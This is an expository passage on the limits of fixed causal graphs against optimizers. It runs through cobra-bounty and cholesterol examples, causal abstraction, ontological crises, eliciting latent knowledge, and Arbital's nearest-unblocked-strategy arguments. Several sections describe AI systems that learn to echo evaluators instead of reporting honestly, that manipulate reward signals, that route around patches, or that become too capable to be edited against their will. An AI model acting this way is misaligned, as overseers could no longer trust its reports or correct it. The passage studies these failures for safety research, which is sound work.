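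Some relations still have no direction after this treatment. While a gas is settling, its temperature and volume drive its pressure, but the law that holds at equilibrium doesn't show which variable was driven. Kalinin stores such a law as a constraint without arrows and calls it a causal zero. It acquires a direction only when somebody intervenes, and the modeler must then name a driver, which is the variable being set, and a target, which is the variable that changes in response.

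The target matters because one equation can determine only one variable. Suppose somebody halves the volume of a gas in a heat bath. If the container is sealed, the pressure doubles. If a valve keeps the pressure constant, half the gas escapes. The law and the driver, volume, are the same in both cases, but the target is pressure in the first and the amount of gas in the second.

Once the modeler has named both, the constraint becomes an ordinary structural equation with arrows into the target. The resulting graph is acyclic only if no path already leads from the target back to another variable in the law. For example, if a technician cools the gas whenever its pressure rises, adding an arrow from temperature to pressure creates a loop.

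Kalinin presents this as a narrow advance on causal constraints models, which it closely resembles. In those models, an intervention determines which constraints still hold. Kalinin's method also turns a constraint into an equation for a particular variable. Pearl had objected to an earlier proposal of this kind, arguing that undirected constraints are unnecessary because a modeler can always go down to a deeper level where every mechanism has a direction. Kalinin answers that the differential equations are that deeper level and the constraint summarizes them at equilibrium. In saying so, Kalinin concedes much of the objection for gases. The answer also doesn't cover accounting identities, such as national income being the sum of its components, which needn't result from a process that settles into equilibrium.

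The valve and the pin still illustrate a risk of using fixed graphs. A modeler who draws an arrow from pressure to volume assumes that nobody will pin the piston, but an optimizer who can reach the pin can reverse the arrow without changing any law of physics.

Kalinin accepts that cyclic models can be valid when a modeler describes a system at a coarser level. *Cyclic Counterfactuals under Shift-Scale Interventions* (2025) argues that they remain appropriate when the modeler is interested in equilibrium, or when measurements are less frequent than the fastest feedback. If villagers respond to a new bounty within a week and officials count snakes once a year, the annual figures don't record the steps in between.

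### The bounty loop, year by year

Suppose instead that the officials set each year's bounty from the previous year's deliveries:

- bounty this year = 1 + deliveries last year / 1,000
- deliveries this year = 1,000 + 500 × bounty this year

If deliveries start at 1,000, the first bounty is 2, which brings in 2,000 snakes. The next bounty is 3, which brings in 2,500. Each year, deliveries move half the remaining distance to 3,000, the solution of the cyclic model.

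With farmers supplying another 500 snakes per unit of bounty, each year's deliveries are 2,000 plus those of the year before. The last column of the table shows what happens if farmers need a year to raise their snakes and so respond to the previous year's bounty:

| Year | Hunters only | Hunters and farmers | Hunters and farmers, with a year's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
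| 1 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 3,500 |
| 3 | 2,750 | 7,000 | 4,750 |
| 4 | 2,875 | 9,000 | 6,125 |

The cyclic model had no solution with the farms, but the unrolled model gives a number for every year. With no delay, the officials pay out 68,000 in the first three years and owe another 72,000 in the fourth, so a treasury of 100,000 runs out in year 4. A one-year delay slows the growth from 2,000 snakes a year to an average of about 1,333, but the cyclic model is the same with or without the delay.

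Unrolling also explains the impossible solution of −5,000 deliveries that appeared when the response rose to 1,500 snakes per unit of bounty. At that response, deliveries go from 1,000 to 4,000, 8,500 and 15,250 in successive years. The equations balance at −5,000, but deliveries move further from that point each year.

### From a time series back to an equilibrium model

Someone who has unrolled a system may still want a compact summary of its long-run behavior. Beretta regards an SCM as a compressed description of a process in time, and proves when that description is accurate for vector autoregressions, which are standard time-series models where each variable is a weighted sum of earlier values of all the variables, plus noise.

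Each arrow's weight in the equilibrium model is the sum of the weights across delays. If one more unit of bounty brings in 300 extra snakes after one year and 200 after two, the equilibrium model has a single arrow with a weight of 500. A district where all 500 arrive after one year has the same equilibrium model.

A snapshot of a system may contain no trace of its causal structure. In an example Beretta cites from Janzing, Rubenstein and Schölkopf, X is independent noise at every step, and Y is half of the previous step's X plus its own noise. X causes Y, yet their values at the same moment are independent. Beretta therefore takes t steps, adds up each variable's deviations from its mean, and divides by √t. Over a long period, both sums contain nearly the same values of X, so the dependence reappears. For a stable autoregression, these long-run sums have the same graph and distribution as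 the equilibrium SCM.

They also match after an intervention, provided that the intervention lasts and leaves the system stable. The second condition can fail even for a simple act such as holding a variable still. Beretta's example resembles a pendulum balanced upright on a moving cart:

- cart = −0.71 × previous tilt + noise
- tilt = 0.71 × previous cart + 1.41 × previous tilt + noise

The system is stable when left alone because the cart keeps moving to catch the pendulum. If somebody holds the cart at 0, the tilt grows by a factor of 1.41 at each step and is 32 times as large after ten steps. The equilibrium SCM does not show this growth, because with the cart at 0 its equation is tilt = 1.41 × tilt + noise, which has the finite solution tilt = −2.4 × noise.

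Beretta proves that holding a variable at a fixed value can't destabilize a stable system of this type if its graph has no loops except from a variable to itself. Adding a constant push can't destabilize the system either, with or without loops. An equilibrium model of a system with feedback is therefore least reliable when an optimizer can fix the value of one of the variables that keep the system stable.

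### Pushes that fade and changes that last

An unrolled graph can also fail to show whether an effect is transient or lasting. *Modifying causal models to distinguish between transient and lasting causal effects* (Steele, Weinberger and colleagues, 2026) describes a tumor that grows toward a maximum size. On day 10 a treatment removes 60 percent of it, which returns it to its original volume. The tumor then grows exactly as before, but ten days behind. A graph with a node for each day has a path from the treatment to every later volume, but it doesn't show that the effect dies away.

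Steele and colleagues distinguish interventions on a system's state, such as the tumor's current volume, from interventions on its dynamics, such as the maximum size it can reach. Under their proposed test, an intervention leaves the dynamics unchanged if the system afterward behaves as it could have without the intervention, starting from some other state or time.

By this test, a single year of bad hunting does not change the dynamics of the bounty loop. If deliveries drop from 3,000 to 1,000, they climb back toward 3,000, passing through 2,000 and 2,500. The farms do change the dynamics, because no starting point would make the original loop add 2,000 snakes every year.

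But a change of state can also last. Adding one unit of enzyme to the reaction once permanently moves the equilibrium concentration of substrate from 0.80 to 0.31, without changing any rate equation. Steele and colleagues allow for such cases, in which a push leads to a different equilibrium under the same dynamics. So an optimizer that can't change any mechanism may still be able to do permanent damage with one push.

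### The same template at every step

Adding time back to a causal graph handles loops and delays well, but it makes the graph large. Ten variables, each copied monthly for ten years, become 1,200 nodes. If each variable may affect every variable one month later, including itself, the graph has 11,900 possible arrows.

Modelers usually keep this manageable by drawing one template and repeating it. They then have to decide on only 100 arrows, and every month of data helps to estimate the same functions. This assumes, as Beretta states explicitly, that each function stays the same over time while its inputs change.

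The farms violate that assumption. Suppose they open in year 3 of the bounty program, after deliveries of 2,000 and 2,500. The template predicts 2,750 snakes, but 4,500 arrive. Officials who compare forecasts with deliveries would notice within a year that something had changed, which is an advantage over a model that describes only the final state. But they couldn't have predicted the change from their unrolled graph, because it contains many copies of the bounty and deliveries variables but no variable for farmed snakes.

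Beretta discusses a similar problem with the climate, where solar activity, volcanoes and ocean circulation may alter the relation between emissions and temperature. The remedy is again to add the omitted influences to the graph, but they are often hard to identify or measure.

A modeler could drop the template and give each year its own functions. The graph could then represent any change in how the bounty affects deliveries, including the one in year 3. But without a theory of how the functions change, the modeler could no longer use the figures from years 1 and 2 to learn about year 3.

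## The view that the variables themselves can change

The officials' variable "deliveries" counts both hunted snakes, which reduce the wild population, and farmed snakes, which don't. No equation that calculates the number of wild cobras from deliveries alone can be right for both. Redrawing the arrow or changing its function won't fix this, because the problem is the variable itself.

Some researchers conclude that modelers should always treat their list of things to measure as provisional. They use the term "ontology" for the variables and categories in which a model describes the world.

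### Ambiguous manipulations

*Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (Spirtes and Scheines, 2004) uses a hypothetical medical example to explain the problem. Researchers conclude that cholesterol causes heart disease and recommend diets that lower it. They don't know that one kind of cholesterol, LDL, causes heart disease while the other, HDL, prevents it. Different diets change LDL and HDL in different proportions, so experiments give different results depending on the diet. The paper calls a manipulation of a variable ambiguous when the variable's new value does not determine the values of the underlying causes.

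Suppose a patient has an LDL level of 130 and an HDL level of 50, and that the patient's risk, on some scale, is LDL minus HDL. Suppose also that every ordinary diet lowers LDL by twice as much as HDL. Researchers who have seen only such diets will find that risk falls by 1 whenever total cholesterol falls by 3. Then two drugs appear that each lower one kind of cholesterol:

| Treatment | LDL | HDL | Total | Risk predicted from total | Actual risk |
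|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 130 | 50 | 180 | 80 | 80 |
| Ordinary diet | 110 | 40 | 150 | 70 | 70 |
| LDL drug | 100 | 50 | 150 | 70 | 50 |
| HDL drug | 130 | 20 | 150 | 70 | 110 |

An optimizer told only to lower the total by 30 will pick whichever drug is cheaper. If that is the drug that lowers HDL, the patient's risk rises from 80 to 110, although the researchers expect it to fall to 70. Risk still equals LDL minus HDL, so no mechanism has changed.

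In Spirtes and Scheines's own version, LDL and HDL cholesterol are each either low or high, and total cholesterol is medium when exactly one of them is high. The probability of heart disease is then 0.8 if LDL is high and 0.1 if HDL is high. In their population, 61 percent of people with a medium total have heart disease, but neither way of giving a patient a medium total produces that rate.

A randomized trial wouldn't reveal the ambiguity. If everyone in the treatment group takes the same drug, the trial gives one clear result, and its data don't show that another drug could reach the same total with the opposite effect. Spirtes and Scheines think it is most informative to report the whole range of possible effects.

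A category can also be sound for one outcome and unsound for another. In a second version of the example, the probability of heart disease depends only on total cholesterol, so a medium total gives 0.3 whether HDL is high or low. But HDL also causes a different disease, with probability 0.9 if HDL is high and 0.2 if it is low. A cardiologist could safely use total cholesterol as a single variable, but a doctor who treats the other disease could not.

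Spirtes's *Variable Definition and Causal Inference* points out that whether an action changes one variable and leaves the rest alone depends on the choice of variables. The paper's example is two particles on a line, neither of which affects the other. Suppose they are at 0 and 4, and somebody moves the first to 2. If the model's variables are the two positions, this action changes only one of them. If the variables are the midpoint and the gap between the particles, the same action changes both, moving the midpoint from 2 to 3 and shrinking the gap from 4 to 2.

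### Causal abstraction

A defender of fixed graphs can answer that the researchers should have split total cholesterol into LDL and HDL. That would work here, but every variable people can use in practice lumps some things together. Only something like the graph of physical states avoids this, and nobody could use it. Modelers therefore need to know when lumping is safe.

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, give a precise condition. They compare a detailed SCM with a coarse SCM of the same system. A function τ summarizes each detailed state, here by adding LDL and HDL, and a function ω translates each detailed intervention into a coarse one. The coarse model is an exact transformation of the detailed one if, for every intervention i on an agreed list,

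τ(result of i in the detailed model) = result of ω(i) in the coarse model

Intervening and then summarizing must give the same result as summarizing and then intervening. Interventions that can be combined in the detailed model must also be combinable in the coarse one. With the ordinary diet, LDL becomes 110 and HDL becomes 40, which we summarize as a total of 150 and a risk of 70. Setting the total to 150 in the coarse model also gives a risk of 70. With the HDL drug, the detailed model gives a risk of 110, but the coarse model still gives 70. The coarse model is therefore exact if the list of interventions contains only diets, but not if the drug is added.

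Rubenstein and colleagues prove that, in a linear model, an analyst can safely replace a group of causes and a group of outcomes with each group's average if every cause has the same total effect per unit on the group of outcomes. LDL and HDL don't meet this condition because their effects on risk are +1 and −1, and neither do hunted and farmed snakes, whose effects on the wild population are −1 and 0. Even when the condition holds, the theorem covers only interventions that set every variable in a group at once, and Rubenstein and colleagues warn that a larger set of interventions would make their transformations inexact.

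*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) shows how much depends on which variables a model includes. In one example, 99 voters in three groups of 33 respond to two advertisements. A coarse model that records only each group's total vote correctly predicts the effect of running either advertisement. But it cannot represent somebody bribing a single voter, because it can only fix a whole group's total, while the detailed model can fix that one vote and let the other 32 in the group vary.

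If a model permits only a few interventions, they may not show whether one variable causes another. Beckers and Halpern describe one model in which X2 copies X1, and another in which the two are independent but every permitted intervention sets both to the same value. Under the looser definitions of abstraction, each model counts as an abstraction of the other. Setting X1 alone would distinguish them, because X2 would follow X1 only in the first model.

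Beckers and Halpern propose a stricter notion, strong abstraction, under which the modeler cannot choose the list. The coarse model must be right about every detailed intervention that has a coarse counterpart, and every coarse intervention must correspond to a detailed one. Some useful models fail this test. For example, a model of a falling object's kinetic and potential energy is accurate unless someone changes only the object's mass, which would change both energies at once. Strong abstraction gives no guarantee about the bribed voter, because the bribe has no coarse counterpart.

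*Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) uses a list of allowed interventions to keep only those that the coarse model can represent. This is reasonable for scientists, who decide which experiments to run. But an optimizer chooses its own actions, and the easiest may be one that the modeler left off the list.

Equilibrium models are also summaries of this kind. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that these models are exact under lasting interventions for certain linear processes, and Beretta proves a similar result for autoregressions.

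### Ontological crises

Goals depend on categories too. Suppose the officials want there to be few wild cobras. Some farmers keep 5,000 cobras in unfenced gardens, where the snakes come and go, and another 8,500 live in the countryside. There are 8,500 wild cobras if the garden snakes don't count as wild and 13,500 if they do, and the officials' written goal doesn't specify which.

An artificial agent can face the same difficulty when it replaces its model of the world with a better one. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. The paper's example is an agent that knows only classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If its programmers give it a quantum model, which may not include atoms, its goal no longer has a clear meaning.

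Such revisions are hard to avoid. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains that an agent that is part of the world is smaller than the world, so it can't store an exact model of it. The paper lists ontological crises among the open problems for such agents.

Defining the agent's goal in terms of its own inputs, such as a reward signal, avoids the crisis because those inputs stay the same when the agent's model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the signal is only a proxy for the changes people want in the world, and the agent may try to manipulate it.

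De Blanc's own approach is to translate the goal. A function φ gives, for each state s in the new model, a probability for each state t in the old one. The utility of a new state is then a weighted average of old utilities:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(t | s) × U_old(t)

The method finds φ together with a translation in the other direction, choosing the pair that best allows each model to simulate the other. If we translate a state from the new model into the old one, predict the effect of an action there, and translate the result back, the answer should be close to the new model's prediction. The two models should also predict similar sensory data.

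De Blanc tests this on an agent that wants to stand at the right end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four positions, then learns it has five. In the best of ten runs, the method matched the new ends with the old ends, the new second position with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It split the new middle position about equally between the old second and third. The agent should therefore still go to the right end, as common sense suggests. If it had wanted to stand in the third of the four positions, the translation would assign a utility of 1 to the fourth of the five and about 0.5 to the middle one.

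De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It works only for models with finitely many states, assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same, and takes too much computation for large models. It also relies on the structure of the two models, which may not include the reason for the goal. If the officials want few wild cobras because cobras bite people, the garden snakes should probably count, but this can't be inferred from a model that doesn't include bites.

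### The pointers problem

A similar problem arises when an AI tries to serve a person whose model of the world differs from its own. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth argues that human values depend on latent variables, which people infer rather than observe directly. He imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. If one world contains a genocide that the pictures don't show, the person will probably rank it about the same as a similar world without one, even though they prefer the world without the genocide.

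An AI can't learn what people value just by learning which observations they like. It has to find whatever in its own model corresponds to the latent variables in people's models, and sometimes nothing does. For instance, a person who wants to please an ancestor's ghost cares about a variable that a more accurate model would probably leave out.

A capable AI may well know what people mean by a word such as "genocide", but its developers still need a training signal that depends on whether a genocide is happening, and evaluators can reward only what they notice.

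A follow-up post, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, says the problem is hard because of Goodhart's law, since an approximate value function is almost never good enough. The cholesterol example suggests that whether an approximation is good enough depends on the kind of error. An optimizer with a slightly wrong weight, minimizing LDL − 0.9 × HDL, would still try to lower LDL and raise HDL, which is what the patient needs. One that ignored the distinction between the two and minimized total cholesterol might lower HDL instead, which could be disastrous.

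### Natural latents and factored space models

Translation would be easier if different minds tended to arrive at the same categories. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) cites evidence that they do. Babies learn new words from a few examples, so they must already have picked out most of the things a word might refer to. Different neural networks also seem to develop similar internal representations.

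Wentworth and Lorell ask when two agents, Alice and Bob, can be sure of such a match. Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to two observable things, X1 and X2, but may use different latent variables to explain them. Each agent's latent variable has to account for everything that X1 and X2 have in common. Alice's is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: given the latent variable, X1 and X2 are independent.
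- Redundancy: X1 alone determines the latent variable, and so does X2 alone.

For example, suppose clerks in two towns each keep a ledger of the day's bounty and the local rainfall, and that the bounty and the two rainfall figures are mutually independent. The bounty is a natural latent because we can learn it from either ledger, and once we know it, reading one ledger doesn't help us predict the other.

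The main theorem is that Alice can guarantee her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, if and only if hers is natural. The bounty shows why being natural is enough. Both ledgers contain the bounty, and all the information they share has to go through Bob's latent variable, so his variable must determine the bounty.

Each ledger alone must determine Alice's variable if that variable is to be a function of whatever latent variable Bob uses. Bob could use the first ledger itself, because anyone who knows the first ledger learns nothing more about it from the second. Alice's variable is then a function of Bob's only if the first ledger determines it. Bob could also use the second ledger, so that ledger must determine Alice's variable too.

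The theorem also holds approximately, which matters because Wentworth and Lorell expect most interesting natural latents to be approximate. Their physical example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Well-separated parts of the gas all have the same temperature, and their detailed states are independent once we know that temperature.

The guarantee holds only if natural latents exist, which is not always the case, and if Alice and Bob agree on the observations and on how to divide them into X1 and X2. The theorem proves that a translation exists but doesn't give Alice a way to find it. It also leaves open whether the things people value are natural latents.

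The theorem also concerns a single distribution of observations, which an optimizer can change. If somebody heats one end of the gas, its parts no longer share a temperature. If somebody bribes one of the clerks to record a false bounty, the two ledgers disagree. In both cases the theorem remains true, but its conditions no longer hold.

Factored space models, which Scott Garrabrant and others developed, are another attempt to relate different levels of description. Ordinary causal graphs handle total cholesterol awkwardly because LDL and HDL determine it by definition rather than causing it. A factored space model starts with a set of independent factors and treats every variable, detailed or coarse, as a function of them. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. Two variables are independent under every choice of probabilities for the factors exactly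 when their histories share no factor. If LDL and HDL are the factors, total cholesterol and risk both have the history {LDL, HDL}, so they can be dependent.

Data can sometimes help identify the factors. The covariance of total cholesterol and risk equals the variance of LDL minus the variance of HDL. If LDL varies more than HDL, total cholesterol and risk are correlated, so they can't be the independent factors. But this test fails for Spirtes's two particles, whose starting positions are independent and have the same normal distribution. This makes their midpoint and the gap between them independent too, so observations fit either description equally well.

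### Eliciting latent knowledge

Even when an AI and its developers share all their categories, the AI may know things that the developers can't observe. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training a capable AI to report its beliefs about such things honestly. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) models this problem with two CIDs, one for the real environment and one for the environment as the AI believes it to be. An answer is truthful if it is correct in the real environment, and honest if it is the most probable answer according to the AI's beliefs.

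In one example, a program labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and a human engineer checks the labels. Suppose the engineer makes no mistakes during training. An honest program gets perfect marks, but so does an "evaluation simulator", which predicts what the engineer will think. The two differ only when the code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to find. The honest program labels that code incorrect, and the simulator labels it correct.

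Friedl and colleagues prove that training may produce the simulator if three conditions hold:

- The training reward depends on whether the AI's answer matches the evaluator's best guess.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes in the training situations but does make some elsewhere.
- The training procedure is indifferent between all agents that act optimally in the training situations.

The proof compares a reward for true answers with a reward for answers that match the evaluator's. Both rewards favor the same behavior throughout training, so a procedure that selects only on performance can't distinguish between the agents that pursue them.

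This result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It rules out a guarantee of honesty, but a procedure that meets the conditions could still happen to produce an honest program. It also doesn't cover procedures that favor honest programs for another reason, such as evidence about their internal workings. Friedl and colleagues suggest interpretability methods, which examine a program's internals, as a source of feedback.

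A firmer conclusion holds when the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the AI can learn to predict. In that case, every AI that acts optimally under all changes in the environment is an evaluation simulator, because repeating the evaluator's mistakes earns more reward than correcting them. This theorem has extra assumptions, including that the AI's answers affect nothing in the environment except the reward.

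Both theorems assume that the AI and its developers use the same variables. Each variable has a unique name, and questions refer to it by that name. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that this sets aside mismatched ontologies, and they ask what would count as an honest answer to a question about something with no counterpart in the AI's model. The assumption makes their negative results more striking, since even agreement on every category doesn't guarantee honesty. But it also prevents their framework from representing the discovery of a new category.

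Friedl and colleagues' treatment of telescopes illustrates this. Astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus that there must be another planet, and in 1846 Johann Galle observed Neptune through a telescope. They model using the telescope as adding a parent to Galle's decision node, with an arrow from something he could now see to his decision about what to report. This works because astronomers already had a variable for the planet. Uranus would be harder to model this way. William Herschel came across it in 1781 without looking for a planet, so a diagram drawn the day before would have had no node for it.

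## The view that no graph drawn in advance can list every route

On the most skeptical view of fixed causal graphs, people who face a strong optimizer in a complicated world should expect it to find a route missing from their graph, however carefully they drew it. The optimizer searches for whatever raises its proxy, and its designers usually haven't closed a route they forgot to draw. Astronomers, by contrast, came to little harm by leaving Uranus off their diagrams, because the planet's orbit didn't depend on what they drew.

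### Patches and their neighbors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, made the informal case for this view in a series of articles on the website Arbital. In the story in Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin, so the programmers penalize that by 100 units of utility. The AI then turns to giving people cocaine, inventing a drug that isn't on the programmers' list, building a separate machine to administer heroin, and paying people to administer it. After each patch, it behaves well until its options expand again. Eventually it becomes too capable for anyone to edit against its will, and it notices that it could alter human brains to produce their own opiates.

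Let U be the AI's utility function, X its best available action, and P a penalty that covers X. The programmers replace U with U − P. Whatever made X score well under U probably also makes similar actions score well, so the new best action is often a similar action that P does not cover.

On a causal graph, each penalty closes one path to the proxy and leaves the others open. Suppose the officials still pay 3 per cobra, and villagers have time for one sideline besides hunting. They can farm snakes for 1 each, buy them from traders in the next district for 1.5, or pay a clerk 2 to record a delivery that never happened:

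| What the officials have banned | Villagers' best sideline | Profit on 5,000 snakes | Wild cobras removed from the district by the sideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Farming | 10,000 | 0 |
| Farming | Buying from traders | 7,500 | 0 |
| Farming and buying | Bribing the clerk | 5,000 | 0 |

Each ban costs the villagers 2,500 and does nothing for the district.

Arbital lists three preconditions for this pattern. The AI must choose actions for their consequences, or search in some similar way. The possible actions must be too varied for the programmers to describe all the neighbors of a bad one. And the AI must lack a complete specification of what the programmers value. A chess program doesn't need endless patches, because its programmers can define checkmate exactly.

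A commenter on the article replies that nobody sensible would build a system to maximize something minus a list of ad hoc penalties, since that design looks doomed. The commenter accepts the danger and disputes only whether anyone will encounter it. Arbital points out that legislators do encounter it, because when they outlaw a profitable practice, businesses often switch to a similar one that barely satisfies the letter of the law.

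*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* discusses a more hopeful idea, that an AI might treat the patches as examples and work out what they have in common. Arbital doubts this would work, because "poisonous" is a simple word to a person, but the set of poisonous molecules has a very irregular shape that a list of examples is unlikely to define. The objection is weaker for an AI that already understands the word from other sources, although its developers would still have to make it act on that understanding.

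### Options the designer didn't consider

Designers can also mispredict an optimizer's first choice, before anyone has patched anything. Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* describes a programmer who considers some options, finds that the one with the highest expected U is also good for people, and concludes that an AI maximizing U will do good. But the AI searches a larger set of options, including one with a higher expected U that the programmer never considered.

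The article's example comes from a 2009 talk in which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should maximize how much better it becomes at compressing its sensory data. He expected this goal to lead to science and art, which reveal hidden patterns. Yudkowsky suggested in the discussion that the AI would meet the goal better by building a device that encrypts a long, regular string of ones and zeros and then reveals the key. The data look random until the key is revealed, and then they compress to almost nothing.

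Arbital's *Missing the weird alternative* offers a psychological explanation for why people leave routes out of a graph. People who look for ways to produce smiles tend to think of ways they would like, such as making people happy, rather than covering the world in tiny molecular smiley faces. If this is right, the routes missing from a graph are disproportionately harmful.

### Rich domains

The difficulty of listing every route depends on the domain. The article *rich domain* calls a domain rich, relative to our intelligence, to the extent that we can't search it for all the best strategies and its known mechanics don't let us easily prove that an event is impossible. Tic-tac-toe is not rich, because a person can work through the whole game. Nobody can search all of chess, but its rules still let us prove some events impossible. For example, no player can have ten queens, because each side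 starts with one queen and eight pawns to promote.

These limits apply to the universe described in *logical game*, which consists of a chessboard and two players. A real player can also bribe the referee, drug the opponent or move a piece while nobody is looking. According to Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich*, most real problems are like this because most things in the world affect many other things.

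The same article qualifies that argument. A pebble thrown on Earth pulls very slightly on the Moon, but nobody could use that pull to achieve anything. A complete causal graph would include an arrow from the pebble to the Moon, even though the arrow isn't a usable route. A system can therefore have far more interactions than ways to exploit it.

### Predicting a better planner

Yudkowsky also argues that we can't predict exactly what a planner more capable than us will do. If we could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, we could play as well as it did by making the same moves. But we can still predict that it will win. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates the difference with an imaginary program called RandomBlue, which picks each move at random using the probabilities we would assign to Deep Blue's move. Our forecast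 for the next move is the same for both programs, but a move we thought unlikely is probably stronger than we realized if Deep Blue makes it and probably a blunder if RandomBlue does.

What matters to chess players is the result, whereas designers who optimize a proxy also need to know how the result will be reached. Officials can be confident that clever villagers will deliver more snakes, but the effect on the wild population depends on whether the villagers hunt the snakes or farm them.

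A commenter on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* asks whether we could predict Deep Blue's moves by working through its calculations on paper. We could, but this would just be a slow way of running Deep Blue. Developers can similarly test a copy of a program in a simulation before they release it. This works well for routes that the simulation includes, but somebody has to decide what to include.

The unpredictability of an optimizer's moves doesn't prove that a fixed graph must omit some of its routes. Deep Blue's opponents couldn't tell which move it would make, but they could list every legal move. A fixed graph only has to contain every route the optimizer could take, not predict which one it will take. Skeptics therefore rely mainly on the claim that the domain is too rich for anyone to list every route in advance.

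In a rich domain, an optimizer can surprise its designers even if it is less capable than they are overall. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* explains that this can happen because the program searches parts of the space that people handle badly. Most anecdotes about surprising AI behavior fit this description.

An optimizer that knows more than its designers creates a more serious problem. *Strong uncontainability* asks how someone from the 10th century would expect a person from the 20th to cool a house. They might suggest moving somewhere colder or diverting a stream through the living room. They wouldn't think of an air conditioner, and they wouldn't expect one to work even if they saw the exact blueprint, because their causal graph would have no arrow from pressure to temperature or from electricity to a compressor.

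How far this view applies today depends on how much we know about the domain. The same article acknowledges that we understand chemistry well enough to be sure that no agent, however clever, can turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. We can be much less sure about human psychology, since people keep discovering surprising ways to influence one another.

### A calculation of coverage

A small calculation shows why the strength of the search matters. Suppose an optimizer could raise its proxy by any of 1,000 usable routes, and a careful modeler leaves each one off the graph with probability 0.5%, independently of the others. On average 5 routes are missing. The chance that none is missing is

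0.995^1000 ≈ 0.7%

An optimizer that examines only a few routes at random will probably never meet a missing one, but a more thorough search almost certainly will:

| Routes examined | Chance of meeting at least one missing route |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 5% |
| 100 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% |

A graph can therefore work well for years against weak optimizers and then fail against a strong one, although nobody has changed the graph or the world it describes.

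This result depends heavily on the assumption that omissions are independent. Suppose the routes fall into 10 families of 100, and the modeler either thinks of a whole family or misses it. If each family is missing with probability 0.5%, the average number of missing routes is still 5, but the chance that none is missing rises to 95%. Someone who thinks of one way to bribe a clerk will probably think of others, so real omissions are likely to cluster to some extent. Clustering makes a complete graph more likely, but an incomplete one may then lack a hundred routes at once.

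An optimizer can also find a route that is missing from the graph without using it. Suppose it examines every route and uses only the best one, and that missing routes are on average no better or worse for the proxy than the rest. The chance that the best route is missing is then 0.5%, however thorough the search.

The designers' precautions change this figure. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 routes harm the goal, so that the best route is harmful with probability 90%. The designers block every harmful route on their graph, which leaves 100 harmless routes and, on average, 4.5 harmful ones that they missed. The chance that the best remaining route is harmful falls to about 4%. The graph has been very useful, but it contains none of the harmful routes that remain. If thousands of villagers search separately and use any route that pays, a single villager who finds a harmful route is enough to harm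 the goal. The chance that the graph is missing at least one harmful route is about 99%.

### Possibilities that nobody can state

A more careful modeler could reduce the 0.5%. Some theoretical biologists make a stronger claim, that no complete list of possibilities exists for evolving systems.

Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012), in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*, start from the physicist's idea of a phase space, the set of all states a system could be in. Physicists choose the quantities that define this space before they write equations of motion. *Beyond Reductionism Twice* (2013) uses the example of seven balls on a billiard table. We can specify every possible arrangement of the balls in advance, even when we can't predict where they will go.

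Longo and colleagues argue that biology differs from physics because evolution keeps creating new relevant quantities. Some fish had lungs, and water got into them. A sac that held both air and water could help a fish float at a constant depth, and it evolved into the swim bladder. A worm or bacterium might then evolve to live only in swim bladders. Before swim bladders existed, nobody studying lungfish would have had a reason to define "buoyancy provided by the bladder" or "number of worms in bladders." Longo and colleagues hold that the uses of an organ are indefinite in number and have no natural order, so no algorithm can list them. Without that list, we can't define the phase space we need to write equations of motion.

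They call the relation between the bladder and the worm enablement, because the bladder made the worm's way of life possible without causing it. *Economics for a creative world* (Koppl, Kauffman and colleagues, 2014) applies the idea to the economy, where a loophole in a law enables a new strategy without causing it. In these terms, the bounty enabled cobra farming, but someone still had to think of it.

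Witt (2014), in *Causality and regularity in a ‘creative world’*, objects that causes and law-like hypotheses apply to novelty and innovation as well. Another economist, Pavel Pelikan, suggested that causes might work by changing probabilities. Koppl and colleagues answer that we can't assign probabilities without first stating the set of possible events, unless we describe the events only in very general terms. The officials, for example, couldn't have given a probability for every scheme the villagers might invent, but they could have given one for "somebody finds a way to produce a dead cobra for less than 3", and that would have been enough to make them cautious.

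The claim that no algorithm can list the possible uses is also too strong. If someone can describe a use in a sentence, a program that prints every possible sentence will eventually print that description. There are about 10^57 strings of 40 letters and spaces, and one of them is "villagers breed cobras to earn the money". The list needs no natural order, because alphabetical order will do. But the program can't pick out the few strings that describe something both feasible and important. For someone trying to anticipate an optimizer, this is almost as bad as having no list, but the obstacle is the amount of searching required, which a better search method can reduce.

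Advocates of the biological argument disagree about how far it goes. *Biocosmology* (2022) concludes that we can't write deterministic laws that predict the development of biological complexity, and reports that some go further and deny that such laws exist even in principle. A reviewer of *The World Is Not a Theorem*, a paper that Kauffman co-wrote, attributes the limit to purely formal mathematics and suggests that other kinds of mathematics might overcome it. Even if such laws exist, our inability to write them is a problem for someone who has to draw a graph now.

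### Rules that generate variables

The best formal reply to the skeptic is to write a rule that generates the variables instead of listing them one by one. Computer scientists call the result an open-universe model.

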